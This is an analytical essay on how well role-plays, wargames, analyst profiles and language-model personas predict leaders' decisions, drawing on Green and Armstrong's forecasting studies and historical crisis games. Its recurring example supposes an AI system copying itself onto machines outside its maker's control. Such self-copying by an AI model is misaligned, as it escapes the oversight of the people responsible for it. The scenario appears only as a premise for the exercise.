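# How Reliable Are Simulated Decisions of Political and Corporate Leaders, and When Is a Rough Simulation Better Than None?

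## What is being simulated, and what would count as reliable

Governments, armies and companies often want to know what a particular leader will do before the leader does it. One way to predict this is to have a stand-in, either a person or, nowadays, a language model, play a president, minister or chief executive in an invented or disguised situation. The choice the stand-in makes is a simulated decision. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces the modern military form of this practice to Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules for playing out tactical manoeuvres and the chief of the General Staff introduced the game to the army. It is hard to tell whether stand-ins choose as the real leaders would, partly because people mean different things when they call a simulation right.

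Suppose a player reads a one-page scenario in which she is the president of a large country. Her security adviser believes that an AI system has begun copying itself onto machines outside its maker's control, but the company denies it. She has twenty minutes to decide whether to seize the company's data centres or leave them alone. After eighteen minutes, she signs the order to seize them.

### The formats

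The exercise described so far is a role-play. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) defines the method as a way to forecast, in which an administrator asks people to play roles and treats their decisions as predictions. The president might sit alone with her page, or another player might play the chief executive and argue with her. When players act out the parties to a conflict in this way and the organisers use the joint outcome as the forecast, the method is called simulated interaction.

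A simulation in which six people sit around a table and play the president, attorney general, chief executive and so on is a tabletop exercise. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, describes a basic kind in which the scenario stays fixed while a facilitator takes the group through a list of problems. In a more advanced tabletop, scripted messages change the scenario during play. For example, nine minutes in, the players might read a note that the chief executive is on television accusing the government of theft.

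A wargame also simulates the consequences of decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the word for a model of warfare in which players' decisions affect events and events affect their decisions, but the same structure works without fighting. After the president signs, somebody has to rule on whether the guards open the gates and whether the system is still running elsewhere, which is called adjudication. NATO's wargaming handbook lists several methods, including expert judgement, agreement among the players, fixed rules and computer models. The president then has to deal with the result in the next round.

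Tabletop exercises and wargames overlap. FEMA's advanced tabletops also take players' decisions into account as the scenario unfolds, and NATO counts even a seminar with no formal adjudication as a wargame. An exercise's label is therefore a poor guide to what happened in it, and it is better to ask what the players' choices could change.

Two further formats need no human player. In a written profile, an analyst describes how a leader thinks and behaves so that readers can infer what the leader would probably choose. In a language-model persona, a model answers questions as the leader, usually following a persona prompt, which is a text instruction describing that person. The CIA uses both. According to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, teams of analysts build profiles from spies' intelligence and public material, and the agency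 has spent two years developing a chatbot that lets them talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers. The agency's chief technology officer praised how quickly and cheaply it had deployed the tool. The article contains no figure for how often the virtual leaders answer as the real ones would.

### Situation, person and process

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches what it simulates, which includes at least the situation, the person and the process of deciding. A simulation can get any of these wrong independently of the others.

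John Hanley, writing in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), asks whether the simulated situation contains the actors who affect the outcome, whether they can make the choices they could really make with the information they would really have, and whether the rules about what follows from an action are accurate. The data-centre page fails some of these tests because it has no courts and offers no middle course, such as sending inspectors or cutting the power for a day. If a real president would have sent inspectors, no player restricted to the page's two options could have predicted it. Armstrong warns that emotionally charged words can bias the players, and suggests that colleagues write separate descriptions of the same situation so that organisers can compare the responses.

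A person playing a president in a simulation may have nothing in common with her, but Armstrong found little evidence that the choice of player is critical, and recommends closely similar players only when the cost is low. One possible reason is that the role itself influences people's decisions. Armstrong cites a 1961 experiment in which Cyert, March and Starbuck gave people the same data but different jobs, and the "cost analysts" made substantially different forecasts from the "market analysts".

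Organisers can ask players to do either what they themselves would do in the role or what the real leader would do. The first instruction invites mirror-imaging, the assumption that a foreign or unfamiliar leader reasons as one would oneself. The second makes the result depend on the player's theory of that leader. The two instructions can produce substantially different outcomes. Armstrong advises running some sessions each way and trusting the forecast less if the results differ.

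A one-page scenario leaves out almost all of the decision process. A real president has advisers who disagree, secret reports that the scenario's author has never seen, people she can call, and perhaps two days to decide where the player had twenty minutes. She also has something to lose. Wargamers try to remove this pressure. NATO wants games to be "safe to fail" because some players who fear being judged refuse to decide at all. That is sensible if the aim is to get people thinking, but it is a problem for forecasting, because real leaders fear judgement too and the simulation ought to reproduce that fear.

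Small matters of procedure can change results. In an experiment on a legal dispute that Armstrong describes, 47 pairs of players read their role instructions before the facts of the case and 47 pairs read them afterwards, and the two groups reached different outcomes. Letting players interact has a larger effect. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) found that asking people to think themselves into the roles of the parties to a conflict improved their forecasts only slightly, whereas groups of novices who took the roles and interacted did much better. The improvement came from adding part of the real process, since the novices were no more like the real protagonists than the people who only imagined the roles. The finding concerns conflicts between parties, though, and may not apply to a president deciding alone.

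Language-model personas raise questions about both the person and the process being simulated. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games played only by language models produce data about language models. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement under pressure, with much of the value coming from how and why players decide, which organisers explore in a discussion afterwards. NATO likewise does not use the term "wargame" for exercises in which an automated system makes the decisions. The argument is a strong objection to treating a model's stated reasons as evidence of how a leader reasons, but testing is needed to establish whether a model's choices match leaders' choices often enough to be useful as forecasts.

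### Games that teach and games that answer a question

Anyone treating the signed order as evidence should first ask what the session was for. Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College wrote in 1966 that a game can give commanders either decision-making experience or decision-making information, and that designers do better to aim for one. NATO similarly distinguishes learning games, which teach through the players' decisions, from analytical games, which let the organisers learn from those decisions.

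Whether a game is meant for training or analysis affects what its players' choices can show. Hanley points out that a game used strictly for training presumes that the questions and the correct answers are already known. Suppose the data-centre game exists to teach officials about an emergency-powers law. The facilitator will want somebody to invoke the law, the script will make the company look guiltier with every message, and the session will have failed if the president does nothing. The seizure then reflects what the game was designed to teach and is very little evidence of how presidents behave. An analytical game has to leave the choice open, and it needs a plan for recording what players did and why. Most games serve both purposes to some degree, as NATO concedes, but a result from a teaching game is misleading when someone presents it in a briefing as a finding.

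### Four standards of reliability

The most demanding standard, and the one most people have in mind, is that the simulation predicts the leader's actual choice. If the player acting as president seizes the data centres, the simulation is right only if the real president would do the same in that situation.

A simulation can instead aim to give the right odds. Armstrong takes the odds from the share of repeated sessions that end in each outcome, so if management's offer leads to a strike in four sessions out of five, the forecast is an 80% chance of a strike. But a fair coin tossed five times comes up heads at least four times in about 19% of tries, so four strikes in five sessions could easily come from a role-play in which a strike is as likely as not. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, split between two descriptions of the situation, and more if the results vary. Even a thousand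 sessions would measure only how much stand-ins differ from one another, and the real president may already have decided.

Another standard is whether a simulation correctly shows how choices change with conditions. For example, half the players might get twenty minutes to decide and the other half a day, or only half might learn that an ally objects. Suppose that 70% of the hurried players seize the data centres and 40% of the others do, while among real presidents the figures would be 30% and 10%. The simulation would greatly overestimate the chance of seizure but correctly show that time pressure makes seizure more likely. Many wargamers say they want something close to this. The JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre for air power, recommends using wargames to show how behaviour and outside factors influence outcomes "rather than predict them". Panda and Reddie's examples of what to look for include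 which intelligence a player discounts and whether working in a team makes players more or less aggressive.

Finally, a simulation can raise possibilities that the planners missed. According to the US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015), players often cannot continue a game until they make decisions nobody had anticipated. The person playing the president might ask who will run the data centres the next morning, given that half the country's hospitals keep their records there. One session is enough to raise such possibilities, even if the player is nothing like the president.

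The best-known testimonial for wargaming belongs under this last standard. Admiral Nimitz told the US Naval War College in 1950 that officers had played out the war with Japan there in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. He was being generous, since Hanley's list of what the games failed to anticipate also includes torpedoes and radar. He was also praising the games for their breadth. Playing nearly every version of a war prepares officers well for the one that happens, but it doesn't help them predict which one that will be.

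Doing well on one standard is therefore little evidence of doing well on the others. A forecaster who answers "no seizure" to every scenario of this sort will usually name the actual choice, because governments seldom seize companies' property, but will learn nothing about what might provoke a seizure. A forecaster who correctly puts the odds between two choices at 70 to 30 and names the likelier one will still be wrong three times in ten.

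Keeping the standards apart also greatly reduces an old disagreement about whether games can predict decisions. The British and NATO handbooks both state flatly that wargames are not predictive; for the UK Ministry of Defence, a game can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. Armstrong, however, uses role-play to predict decisions. But the British handbook ties its warning to the risk of drawing false lessons from a single run, and accepts that repeated games support firmer conclusions. Armstrong has in mind short role-plays, run several times, preferably with a fixed list of possible decisions. Peter Perla, a wargame designer writing in the collection by Downes-Martin and colleagues, sums up the practitioners' view as "Games do not predict—people do." He also accepts that games come closer than other techniques to showing how people will act, because players have to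 react instead of guessing how they would react.

Perla warns that when repeated games on the same subject end the same way, the cause may lie in the real world or in something the games share. For example, ten out of ten simulated presidents may seize the data centres because the page they all read made the company sound guilty.

### Baselines, and the trouble with a single crisis

Suppose a simulation correctly predicts a leader's choice 60% of the time. Whether that is impressive depends on how accurate a forecaster could have been without it.

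To count as reliable, a simulation must at least predict decisions better than chance. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, gave participants disguised accounts of eight real conflicts and a list of possible decisions for each. In one, based on a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, the downstream country could declare war, bomb its neighbour's dam, or have the neighbour release the water voluntarily. A random pick among these three options is right 33% of the time. The chance rate was 17% for another conflict and averaged 28% across all eight.

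Unaided judgement, a forecast made without any formal method, is the more practical comparison because most managers and ministers rely on it. Green's students averaged 31% with it, hardly better than picking at random. Their accuracy ranged from 64% on a nurses' pay dispute to 5% on a protest by artists. The 5% is far below chance, which means that the description led nearly everyone to the same wrong answer. Experts may not be much more accurate, since those in Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2021), did no better than chance when using unaided judgement.

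Green compares a new method with a baseline by the share of the baseline's error that the new method removes. If the baseline is right b% of the time and the new method a%, that share is (a − b) / (100 − b). If chance is right 28% of the time, a method that is right 64% of the time would remove 36 of the 72 points of error, or half.

A base rate is how often something happened in similar past cases. In Armstrong's example, a forecaster predicting whether a town will fluoridate its water can look up the proportion of comparable towns that voted no. Experts in Green's thesis who worked methodically from analogous conflicts did better than chance. Comparable cases are harder to find for the data centres. President Truman's seizure of the American steel mills in 1952 might be one, but a list of such cases would be short, and people would disagree about what belongs on it.

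A simulation with a good record may be no more accurate than a simpler method. Students at Washington and Lee University have held mock conventions since 1908 to predict a party's presidential nominee, and through 1984 they were right 13 times out of 18. In the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, Armstrong counts eight correct predictions for the convention and eight for the poll leader.

All these comparisons need many cases, but each crisis happens only once. If the simulation gave an 80% chance of seizure and the president holds back, the forecast may still have been good, since such events fail to happen one time in five. Checking whether about four in five of these forecasts come true takes a large number of them, and collecting that many means treating a strike, a takeover and a border dispute as the same kind of event. Some decisions have no past cases at all. Panda and Reddie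 note that there has never been a nuclear war between states to compare a game with.

Researchers get round this by using past conflicts whose outcomes they already know, but this creates other problems. Participants may recognise the case, so Green disguised the names and threw out the answers of anyone who identified it. The choice of cases can also bias the result. Armstrong admits that researchers may pick conflicts that ended surprisingly, on which unaided judgement does worst. Someone also has to decide how to classify the outcome. If the company hands over its keys an hour before the soldiers arrive, one reader will score that as a seizure and another as a settlement. Armstrong recommends having each player write down the decision separately and, where it needs interpreting, using independent coders who do not know the purpose of the study.

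## Role-play forecasts checked against real decisions

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong have directly tested whether role-play predicts real decisions. In 2005, Green looked for studies comparing forecasting methods on real conflicts and found only his own and Armstrong's. Most of their players were university students, and many sessions took place in lecture theatres.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six conflicts, including a pay dispute between a New Zealand hospital company and its nurses. He wrote an account of the dispute from published sources and interviews with both sides, and ended it just after a one-day strike, when management was offering 5% and the nurses were demanding 7%. He changed the names after one volunteer refused to play a real person. He also listed three ways the dispute might end.

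Each student received a description of one role and adopted it before reading about the dispute. In each group of five, two students played management, two played the union and one played a mediator. They wore badges with their characters' names, introduced themselves in character and arranged their own meetings. If the sides had not settled after thirty minutes, they had to accept the mediator, a rule that imitated a new employment law. Green told them to improvise as long as they stayed in role. When a group reached a decision or ran out of time, each player ticked the option closest to what the group had decided, or would have decided with more time. In 18 of the 22 groups (82%), the result matched the real settlement, a compromise. A random pick would be right 33% of the time.

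Green also gave the same material to people who did not role-play. Some were students, who read about all the roles and used unaided judgement to pick the most likely option. Others were specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of choices in which each party's best move depends on what the others do. Green wrote to 558 game theorists and received forecasts from 21.

The students' 207 unaided forecasts were right 28% of the time, compared with 27% for chance. The game theorists' 99 forecasts were right 37% of the time, and the 158 role-plays, which involved 933 players, were right 64% of the time. These figures are averages across the six conflicts, with each conflict weighted equally.

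Some commentators, including Erev, Roth and colleagues, suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that the criticisms did not undermine his preference for role-play. To test game theorists more fairly, he used their publications to identify conflicts they considered suitable, and in 2005 he added three: a corporate takeover, a dispute over river water and an employee's complaint about the grading of her job. He also dropped one of the original six, about a drug called Panalba, because no opposing party was present. Game theorists did do better on the new conflicts, where 39% of their forecasts were right, compared with 26% on the older ones. Over all eight conflicts, their 101 forecasts were right 31% of the time, the same rate as 354 forecasts by unaided students, while the 105 simulated interactions were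 right 62% of the time.

The table lists the eight conflicts by who was deciding, with the number of forecasts in brackets. Most of the figures are Green's. The column for structured analogies, a method in which experts forecast from similar past conflicts, comes from Green and Armstrong's *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004).

| Who decided | Conflict | Options | Unaided students | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Role-play |
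|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 3 | 51% (35) | 75% (8) | 92% (12) | 90% (10) |
| Government and union | Dutch artists' museum sit-in | 6 | 5% (60) | 6% (17) | 27% (11) | 29% (14) |
| Union and employer | Nurses' pay | 3 | 64% (45) | 50% (14) | 57% (14) | 82% (22) |
| Union and team owners | American football players' pay | 4 | 13% (38) | 29% (17) | 57% (14) | 60% (10) |
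| Two company boards | Alltel's bid for CenturyTel | 4 | 29% (34) | 0% (7) | 8% (12) | 40% (10) |
| Executives of two companies | Philco's plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 3 | 15% (68) | 23% (13) | 50% (12) | 75% (12) |
| Managers within one company | British Steel's investment in new plants | 3 | 35% (43) | 22% (18) | 38% (8) | 59% (17) |
| Individual and employer | Regrading of an employee's job | 4 | 35% (31) | 43% (7) | 36% (14) | 60% (10) |
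| **Average of the eight** | | | 31% | 31% | 46% | 62% |
| One board, no opponent present | Upjohn and the drug Panalba | 5 | 34% (68) | 84% (19) | – | 76% (83) |

Role-play forecasts were more accurate than those of the unaided students and the game theorists in all eight conflicts, but their accuracy ranged from 29% to 90%. A planner who ran a single session on a new conflict would have little idea where in that range role-play's accuracy for that conflict fell.

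Role-play forecasts improve considerably when researchers run several sessions and take the most common result. That result was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the most common answer among the game theorists was right in three. The exception was the artists' sit-in, where the Dutch government gave in to the artists' demands. Only four of fourteen sessions ended that way. Nine others ended in one of two similar but lesser concessions, one of which was the most common result. This method works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, so a hundred more sessions of the sit-in would probably have made the wrong forecast look more certain.

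### Acting it out and thinking it through

Imagining oneself in an opponent's position, which Green and Armstrong call role thinking, produced forecasts little better than chance in their 2011 test on nine conflicts. Chance accuracy was 28%. The 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, made 101 forecasts and were right 31% of the time, while 103 undergraduates made 107 forecasts and were right 33% of the time. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

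In an older test with a similar result, Armstrong gave 48 pairs of people role descriptions for the Philco and Dutch cases, asked them to discuss the situation from the decision makers' point of view, and then had them predict the outcome. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of pairs who had not seen the roles, so knowing what each side wanted was evidently not enough to improve the predictions.

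One likely reason is that each move in a negotiation depends on the moves before it. To predict the outcome by thought alone, a forecaster has to guess the first offer, the reply, the response to that reply, and so on. If she has a 70% chance of guessing each move correctly, her chance of guessing four in a row is only 24%. This overstates the difficulty, since different sequences of moves can lead to the same settlement, but errors do accumulate. Role-players don't have to guess the other side's reply, because they hear it before they respond.

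The CenturyTel takeover shows how this might work. CenturyTel had offered to sell Alltel its mobile telephone business. Alltel refused, then bid for the whole company over the objections of CenturyTel's board, but in the end it bought the mobile business. None of the seven game theorists predicted this, nor did any of the eight experts who used unaided judgement. The outcome seems odd, since Alltel had already turned the deal down. Yet four of the ten groups of students reached it, perhaps because two sides that cannot agree on anything larger tend to return to an earlier offer.

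A meeting can also change what people want to do. Armstrong describes an experiment by Kerr and colleagues on student juries, in which some jurors believed their verdict would count and others, the mock jurors, knew it would not. Before discussion, about half of the 117 mock jurors thought the defendant guilty, which suggested that about half the mock juries would convict. None did, and only one of the twelve juries that believed the case was real convicted. The mock juries' verdicts were therefore a good guide to the verdicts of the juries that believed the case was real, unlike the mock jurors' opinions before discussion.

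Participants do not always believe the results of their own role-play. Green interviewed a manager at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company whose executives had role-played their competitors in a newly divided market. The resulting behaviour was so far from what the executives thought would or should happen that they ignored it. The manager said the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost." This is one manager's recollection, and there is no record of how many similar exercises predicted wrongly.

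Some of role-play's advantage may come from role descriptions that steered players towards the real outcome. In the Philco case, both sides read that their careers were at stake, but the players selling the scheme also read "It's your job to sell" it, while the supermarket's executives read that their job was to discuss the pros and cons. The football negotiators on each side read that they regarded the other side's statements as "hogwash". Instructions like these push players towards a deal in the first case and a strike in the second, and whoever wrote the Philco description already knew that the supermarket had accepted. Armstrong's 48 pairs read the role descriptions and still got the answer wrong, so reading them was not enough to reveal the outcome, but the descriptions could still have influenced people who had to act on them.

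The football case is reassuring on this point because Armstrong's team wrote it in early 1982, before negotiations had begun. Six of ten role-plays gave the correct result, and Armstrong's forecast of a strike appeared in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* on 8 July that year, well before the players walked out. Meanwhile, an insurance company was selling insurance against a strike at prices that implied a much lower risk.

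### The Panalba case

Armstrong asked groups of seven to play the board of the Upjohn Corporation, which made the drug Panalba, and decide what to do after medical scientists had unanimously concluded from a 20-year study that it should be taken off the market. The groups had 45 minutes to choose among five responses. These ranged from the least harmful to the public, recalling the drug and destroying it, to the most harmful, selling it as hard as possible while using legal, political and other means to prevent a ban.

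Armstrong ran 83 such groups in 12 countries, the last in 1988. None decided to remove the drug, and 76% chose the harshest option, which was to go on marketing it and fight the ban, as Upjohn really did. Yet when he asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, with no role, only 2% chose that option. Brief and colleagues later tested the role without the meeting by asking 44 people to imagine being board members who could not attend and had to send in a vote. Of these, 39% voted to withdraw the drug, but when people from the same study met as boards, none of the boards withdrew it.

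The role moved people part of the way, and meeting with colleagues in the same role seems to have moved them further. Polling thoughtful individuals may therefore be a poor way to predict what a cabinet will decide. The result also means that interaction can matter even when no opponent is present.

Green found that 84% of the game theorists predicted what Upjohn would do, compared with 76% of the role-playing boards. With only 19 game theorists, the eight-point gap could easily be luck, but their success still needs explaining, given how badly they did elsewhere. Green borrows an explanation from the economist Herbert Gintis, who argues that people pursue their own interests much as textbooks assume when they deal with an anonymous market, but behave quite differently face to face. Upjohn's customers were absent and anonymous, so a forecaster could get the right answer by assuming that the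 company would protect its profits, without considering how anyone would respond.

*Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) excludes the Panalba case because it involved no interaction between opposing parties. Without it, game theorists score 28%, no better than chance, and role-play scores 61%. Armstrong also proposed calling what remained "simulated interaction", and Green adopted both changes. The distinction is reasonable, and dropping the case lowered role-play's average too. But a year earlier Armstrong had counted Panalba as evidence for role-play, and he excluded it only after game theorists had done well on it.

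Losing the Panalba case is awkward for anyone interested in leaders, because a president deciding with her advisers whether to seize a company's data centres, with nobody from the company in the room, has more in common with Upjohn's board than with the nurses and their employer. Panalba suggests that role-play can work for such decisions too, but that a simpler assumption about what the decision maker stands to gain may work equally well. However, Upjohn refused to answer questions, and Armstrong invented some details to bring out how extreme the situation was.

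### What expertise was worth

Most people expect experts to forecast decisions better than students. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and conflict specialists how accurate each forecasting method would be, after telling them that chance was 28%. The median guesses were 30% for novices using unaided judgement, 40% for novices using simulated interaction (role-play) and 50% for game theorists. These guesses were nearly right for unaided novices, too low for role-play and far too high for game theorists.

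More experience did not help the game theorists either. Those with under five years in the field were right 38% of the time, compared with 29% for those with more. Spending longer on a forecast did not improve accuracy. Conflict specialists using unaided judgement also did poorly in Green and Armstrong's tests, with 32% of their forecasts correct. A published response, *Comment: Experts who don't know they don't know*, describes this as sad but unsurprising, and cites Philip Tetlock's long study of hundreds of political experts, whose forecasts were also often inaccurate.

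The result is better evidence about game theorists than about game theory. Green defined the method as whatever game theorists do when given a practical problem, and few of them seem to have built a model. Green had five economics students read the explanations that came with the forecasts and rate, from 0 to 10, how far each one applied game theory. The average rating was 2.2. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of the theory were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Green accepts that a proper test would require the participants to produce models.

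Experts were more useful when they were asked for evidence instead of an opinion. In Green and Armstrong's structured analogies method, an administrator describes the conflict and recruits people likely to know of similar ones. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes how each resembles and differs from the current conflict, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and chooses the outcome each case suggests from a list of possible outcomes. The administrator then uses the outcome suggested by the highest-rated case as that expert's forecast, even if the expert personally expects a different one.

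Green and Armstrong illustrate the reasoning behind this with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped a team design a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member about similar projects, and he said that about 40% had been abandoned and the rest had taken at least seven years. He had known this when the team made its guesses but had not used it until Kahneman asked. The team's project ended up taking eight years.

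Structured analogies gave the right answer 46% of the time in the 2004 paper, and Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports 45%. That is well above unaided experts and well below role-play, which was more accurate than structured analogies in seven of the eight conflicts and slightly less accurate in the dispute over the Euphrates. Using a mechanical rule to turn the analogies into forecasts helped. In 22 cases where the experts' personal forecasts contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

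One completed questionnaire on the CenturyTel bid shows how the method goes wrong. The expert listed three cases and rated their similarity to the bid: a bank takeover (8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The forecast followed the bank takeover, which pointed to Alltel buying the whole company at about its offer price. The facilities merger, rated least similar, pointed to the sale of the mobile business alone, which is what happened.

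The method worked best for experts who could recall at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Their forecasts were right 60% of the time, about as often as role-play, so this specific kind of experience may help. General experience did not help. Specialists with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than newer ones, and discussing the problem with colleagues brought no gain. However, the 60% rests on only 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict. For the seizure of a company's data centres, or any other rare event, an administrator might also struggle to find an expert with the relevant experience.

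### How much weight eight conflicts can bear

The 62% comes from 105 role-plays of only eight conflicts. Groups that role-played the same conflict read the same description, including any faults in it, and were scored against the same real outcome, so their results are not independent. If they were, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. Treating the eight conflicts as the sample is closer to the truth and gives a margin of about 17 points, or a range from 45% to 79%. Even the bottom of that range is well above the 31% for unaided students. Role-play also did better than game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen only once in 256 tries if the two were equally accurate.

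The studies also overlap. The eight conflicts in the 2005 study include all five that Green kept from 2002, and 36 of the 105 sessions come from Armstrong's work in the 1980s. The 64% and 62% figures therefore rest mostly on the same evidence. The 2005 study added three conflicts with ten sessions each, and role-play scored 63% on them. That is a real success because these cases were chosen to suit rival methods, but it covers only three conflicts.

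A harder problem is how the researchers chose their conflicts. They needed disputes that were well documented, over or nearly over, and obscure enough to disguise, and such disputes tend to be eventful. Armstrong checked whether the sample favoured conflicts that are hard to forecast with unaided judgement. Role-play removed 48% of the error in the three conflicts that unaided judges found easiest and 50% in the three they found hardest, so its advantage did not depend on difficult cases. He also left out each conflict in turn, and role-play remained much more accurate than the game theorists every time. Neither check covers conflicts that never entered the sample, such as the many threatened strikes that end in a routine renewal of last year's contract. If role-players, told to defend their side, tend to produce dramatic outcomes, they would do worst on these cases.

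Green's eight conflicts do not include a real one that Armstrong had studied. Armstrong and a fellow editor of an academic journal were negotiating royalties with their publisher, and the talks collapsed. Armstrong reports that 42% of 24 role-plays ended without agreement, while only 12% of forecasters expected that result. Role-play was again more accurate, but most sessions still got the outcome wrong. Adding this case to the eight would lower role-play's average accuracy to about 60%. Armstrong himself had been confident of a deal and did not think to run the role-play until afterwards.

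The lists of options make every method look better than it would in practice. A forecaster picks from three to six possibilities, one of them correct, and never has to think of the answer, as a government adviser usually must. Green notes that for all but the nurses' and footballers' disputes, the researchers compiled the lists after the conflict was over, when they knew which outcome to include. The role-players also saw the list before they began and knew they would have to match their decision to it, which may have steered them towards one of the listed outcomes.

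The scores also depend on how finely the list of options divides the possible outcomes. In the football case, 88% of the game theorists predicted a strike, but they split evenly between a short, a medium and a long one, so only 29% were scored as correct. For a team owner who only wanted to know whether to expect a strike, 88% of the forecasts would have been right. In the dispute over the employee's grade, Green concedes that two or perhaps three of the four options could count as partly right.

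To deal with this, Green asked five people who knew the outcomes to rate every option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6, game theorists' forecasts 4.3 and random picks 4.1. The ranking stayed the same, although the raters agreed only modestly with one another. For three of the eight conflicts, most raters thought no listed option fully described what had happened.

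Green and Armstrong expected role-play to do best, and they wrote most of the descriptions and ran the sessions themselves. Armstrong also helped get the 2002 paper published. He thought its findings were so unwelcome that peer reviewers would reject the paper, so with the editor's permission he told Green in advance that the journal would accept it, provided Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. He then wrote a favourable assessment of it for the same volume. Armstrong discloses all this, and he argues that the design favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered, could take as long as they liked and had put their names to the results, while the role-players were often students in a class. He also asks for someone who believes in game theory to repeat the work. That would be the most useful test, because someone sceptical of role-play would write different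 descriptions and choose different conflicts.

Few of the people in these conflicts resemble a head of state. The parties include nurses, footballers, artists, shop executives and one aggrieved employee. In the artists' sit-in, the students played officials with authority to settle, not ministers. Only the dispute between Iraq and Syria set one national government against another. Half the unaided students, three-quarters of the game theorists and eleven of the twelve experts using analogies predicted its outcome correctly without role-play, so it is weak evidence for the value of role-play. Armstrong also mentions senior American officers who role-played the bombing of North Vietnam and correctly foresaw that a limited campaign would fail, but he offers this as an anecdote, with no count of sessions and no rival forecast for comparison.

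## Crisis games set beside what happened

Some organisers have built simulations around particular presidents, ministers and generals whose real choices are now known. These simulations bear more directly than Green and Armstrong's studies on whether a stand-in chooses as a leader would, but they are weaker as experiments because each organiser ran only a few games and most were not trying to measure accuracy.

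### July 1914

*An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) describes two runs at Northwestern University in the summer of 1961. Students played the leaders who took Europe to war in 1914, and the researchers tried to match each student's personality to the leader's.

They first had to decide which leaders to include, and they gave influence more weight than rank. Philippe Berthelot had no formal authority to bind France, but he was running its foreign ministry that July because his superiors were on a mission to Russia. The acting foreign minister, a novice who was really the minister of justice, relied on him heavily. They also considered how much material survived, which favoured Conrad, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, because his country's political leaders had left little biographical evidence.

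The researchers then coded a small sample of material on each man, using trait categories from standard personality questionnaires, so they could look for similar students. Nobody checked whether a second coder would have found the same traits, and Hermann and Hermann call the selected traits tentative approximations. A student could therefore match the traits coded for Berthelot, for example, without being much like him.

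The students played the Inter-Nation Simulation, a game in which players run invented countries. They received a disguised history of the world, policy statements, personality sketches and disguised versions of real diplomatic messages from the crisis. Students played five powers, but no one played Serbia, whose quarrel with Austria-Hungary set off the crisis.

Scoring a run by whether it ended in war would be crude, because the result can depend on when the run stops. On 29 July 1914 Russia ordered general mobilisation and then cancelled it. It gave the order again the next day, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. A perfect simulation that stopped on the evening of 29 July would seem to show Russia backing down. Two runs are also far too few to establish how often a simulated crisis leads to war. Hermann and Hermann say they were trying out ways to evaluate simulations, not validating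 this one.

One of those ways was to code how much hostility the simulated leaders expressed and compare it with the hostility in the documents of 1914. One such comparison gave a statistically significant result for the five powers in the game, but a similar test by the political scientist Dina Zinnes, which included Serbia, did not. The first result is fragile because it depends on leaving out the country at the centre of the crisis.

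The disguise was also imperfect. Afterwards the players compared the simulation with a list of historical events, and some ticked the First World War. Most ticked several events, so it is hard to tell how many had recognised it. A messenger also seems to have suggested the parallel to several players near the end of one run. A player who recognises July 1914 knows how it ended, and may copy the real leaders or try to do better.

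The pilot therefore leaves open whether matching personalities makes a simulation more accurate. Finding out would take many runs with matched players and many with unmatched ones. Hermann and Hermann published six years after their two runs, and by then nobody had carried out a fuller set of runs.

### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The Pentagon's SIGMA games had much more senior players. The wargame researcher Jacob Ganz counted ten games between 1962 and 1967, all about the growing conflict in South-East Asia, in the Hoover Institution's panel discussion *To War or Not to War* (2024). Teams played the governments involved and sent written moves to a control team of experts, who decided what happened next and described the new situation. According to the archive's summary of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the April 1964 game lasted four days and had three teams of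 about 15 people, with each team making two moves.

The players that year included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, John McCone, the director of the CIA, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force. Americans also played the government in Hanoi. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that General Earle Wheeler, then the army's chief of staff, led the North Vietnamese team in the late-summer game. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, believes that John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, played on that side in both 1964 games.

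These stand-ins got Hanoi's main decision right. American strategists hoped that bombing North Vietnam would persuade its leaders to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. In the game, Hanoi responded by sending more troops south. The historian Mark Moyar told the Hoover panel that the real government sent its first complete division south after the American election of November 1964, and was sending large numbers of troops by late 1965. That division left before the sustained bombing began, so the order of events differed from the game, but the bombing did not stop Hanoi from sending more troops.

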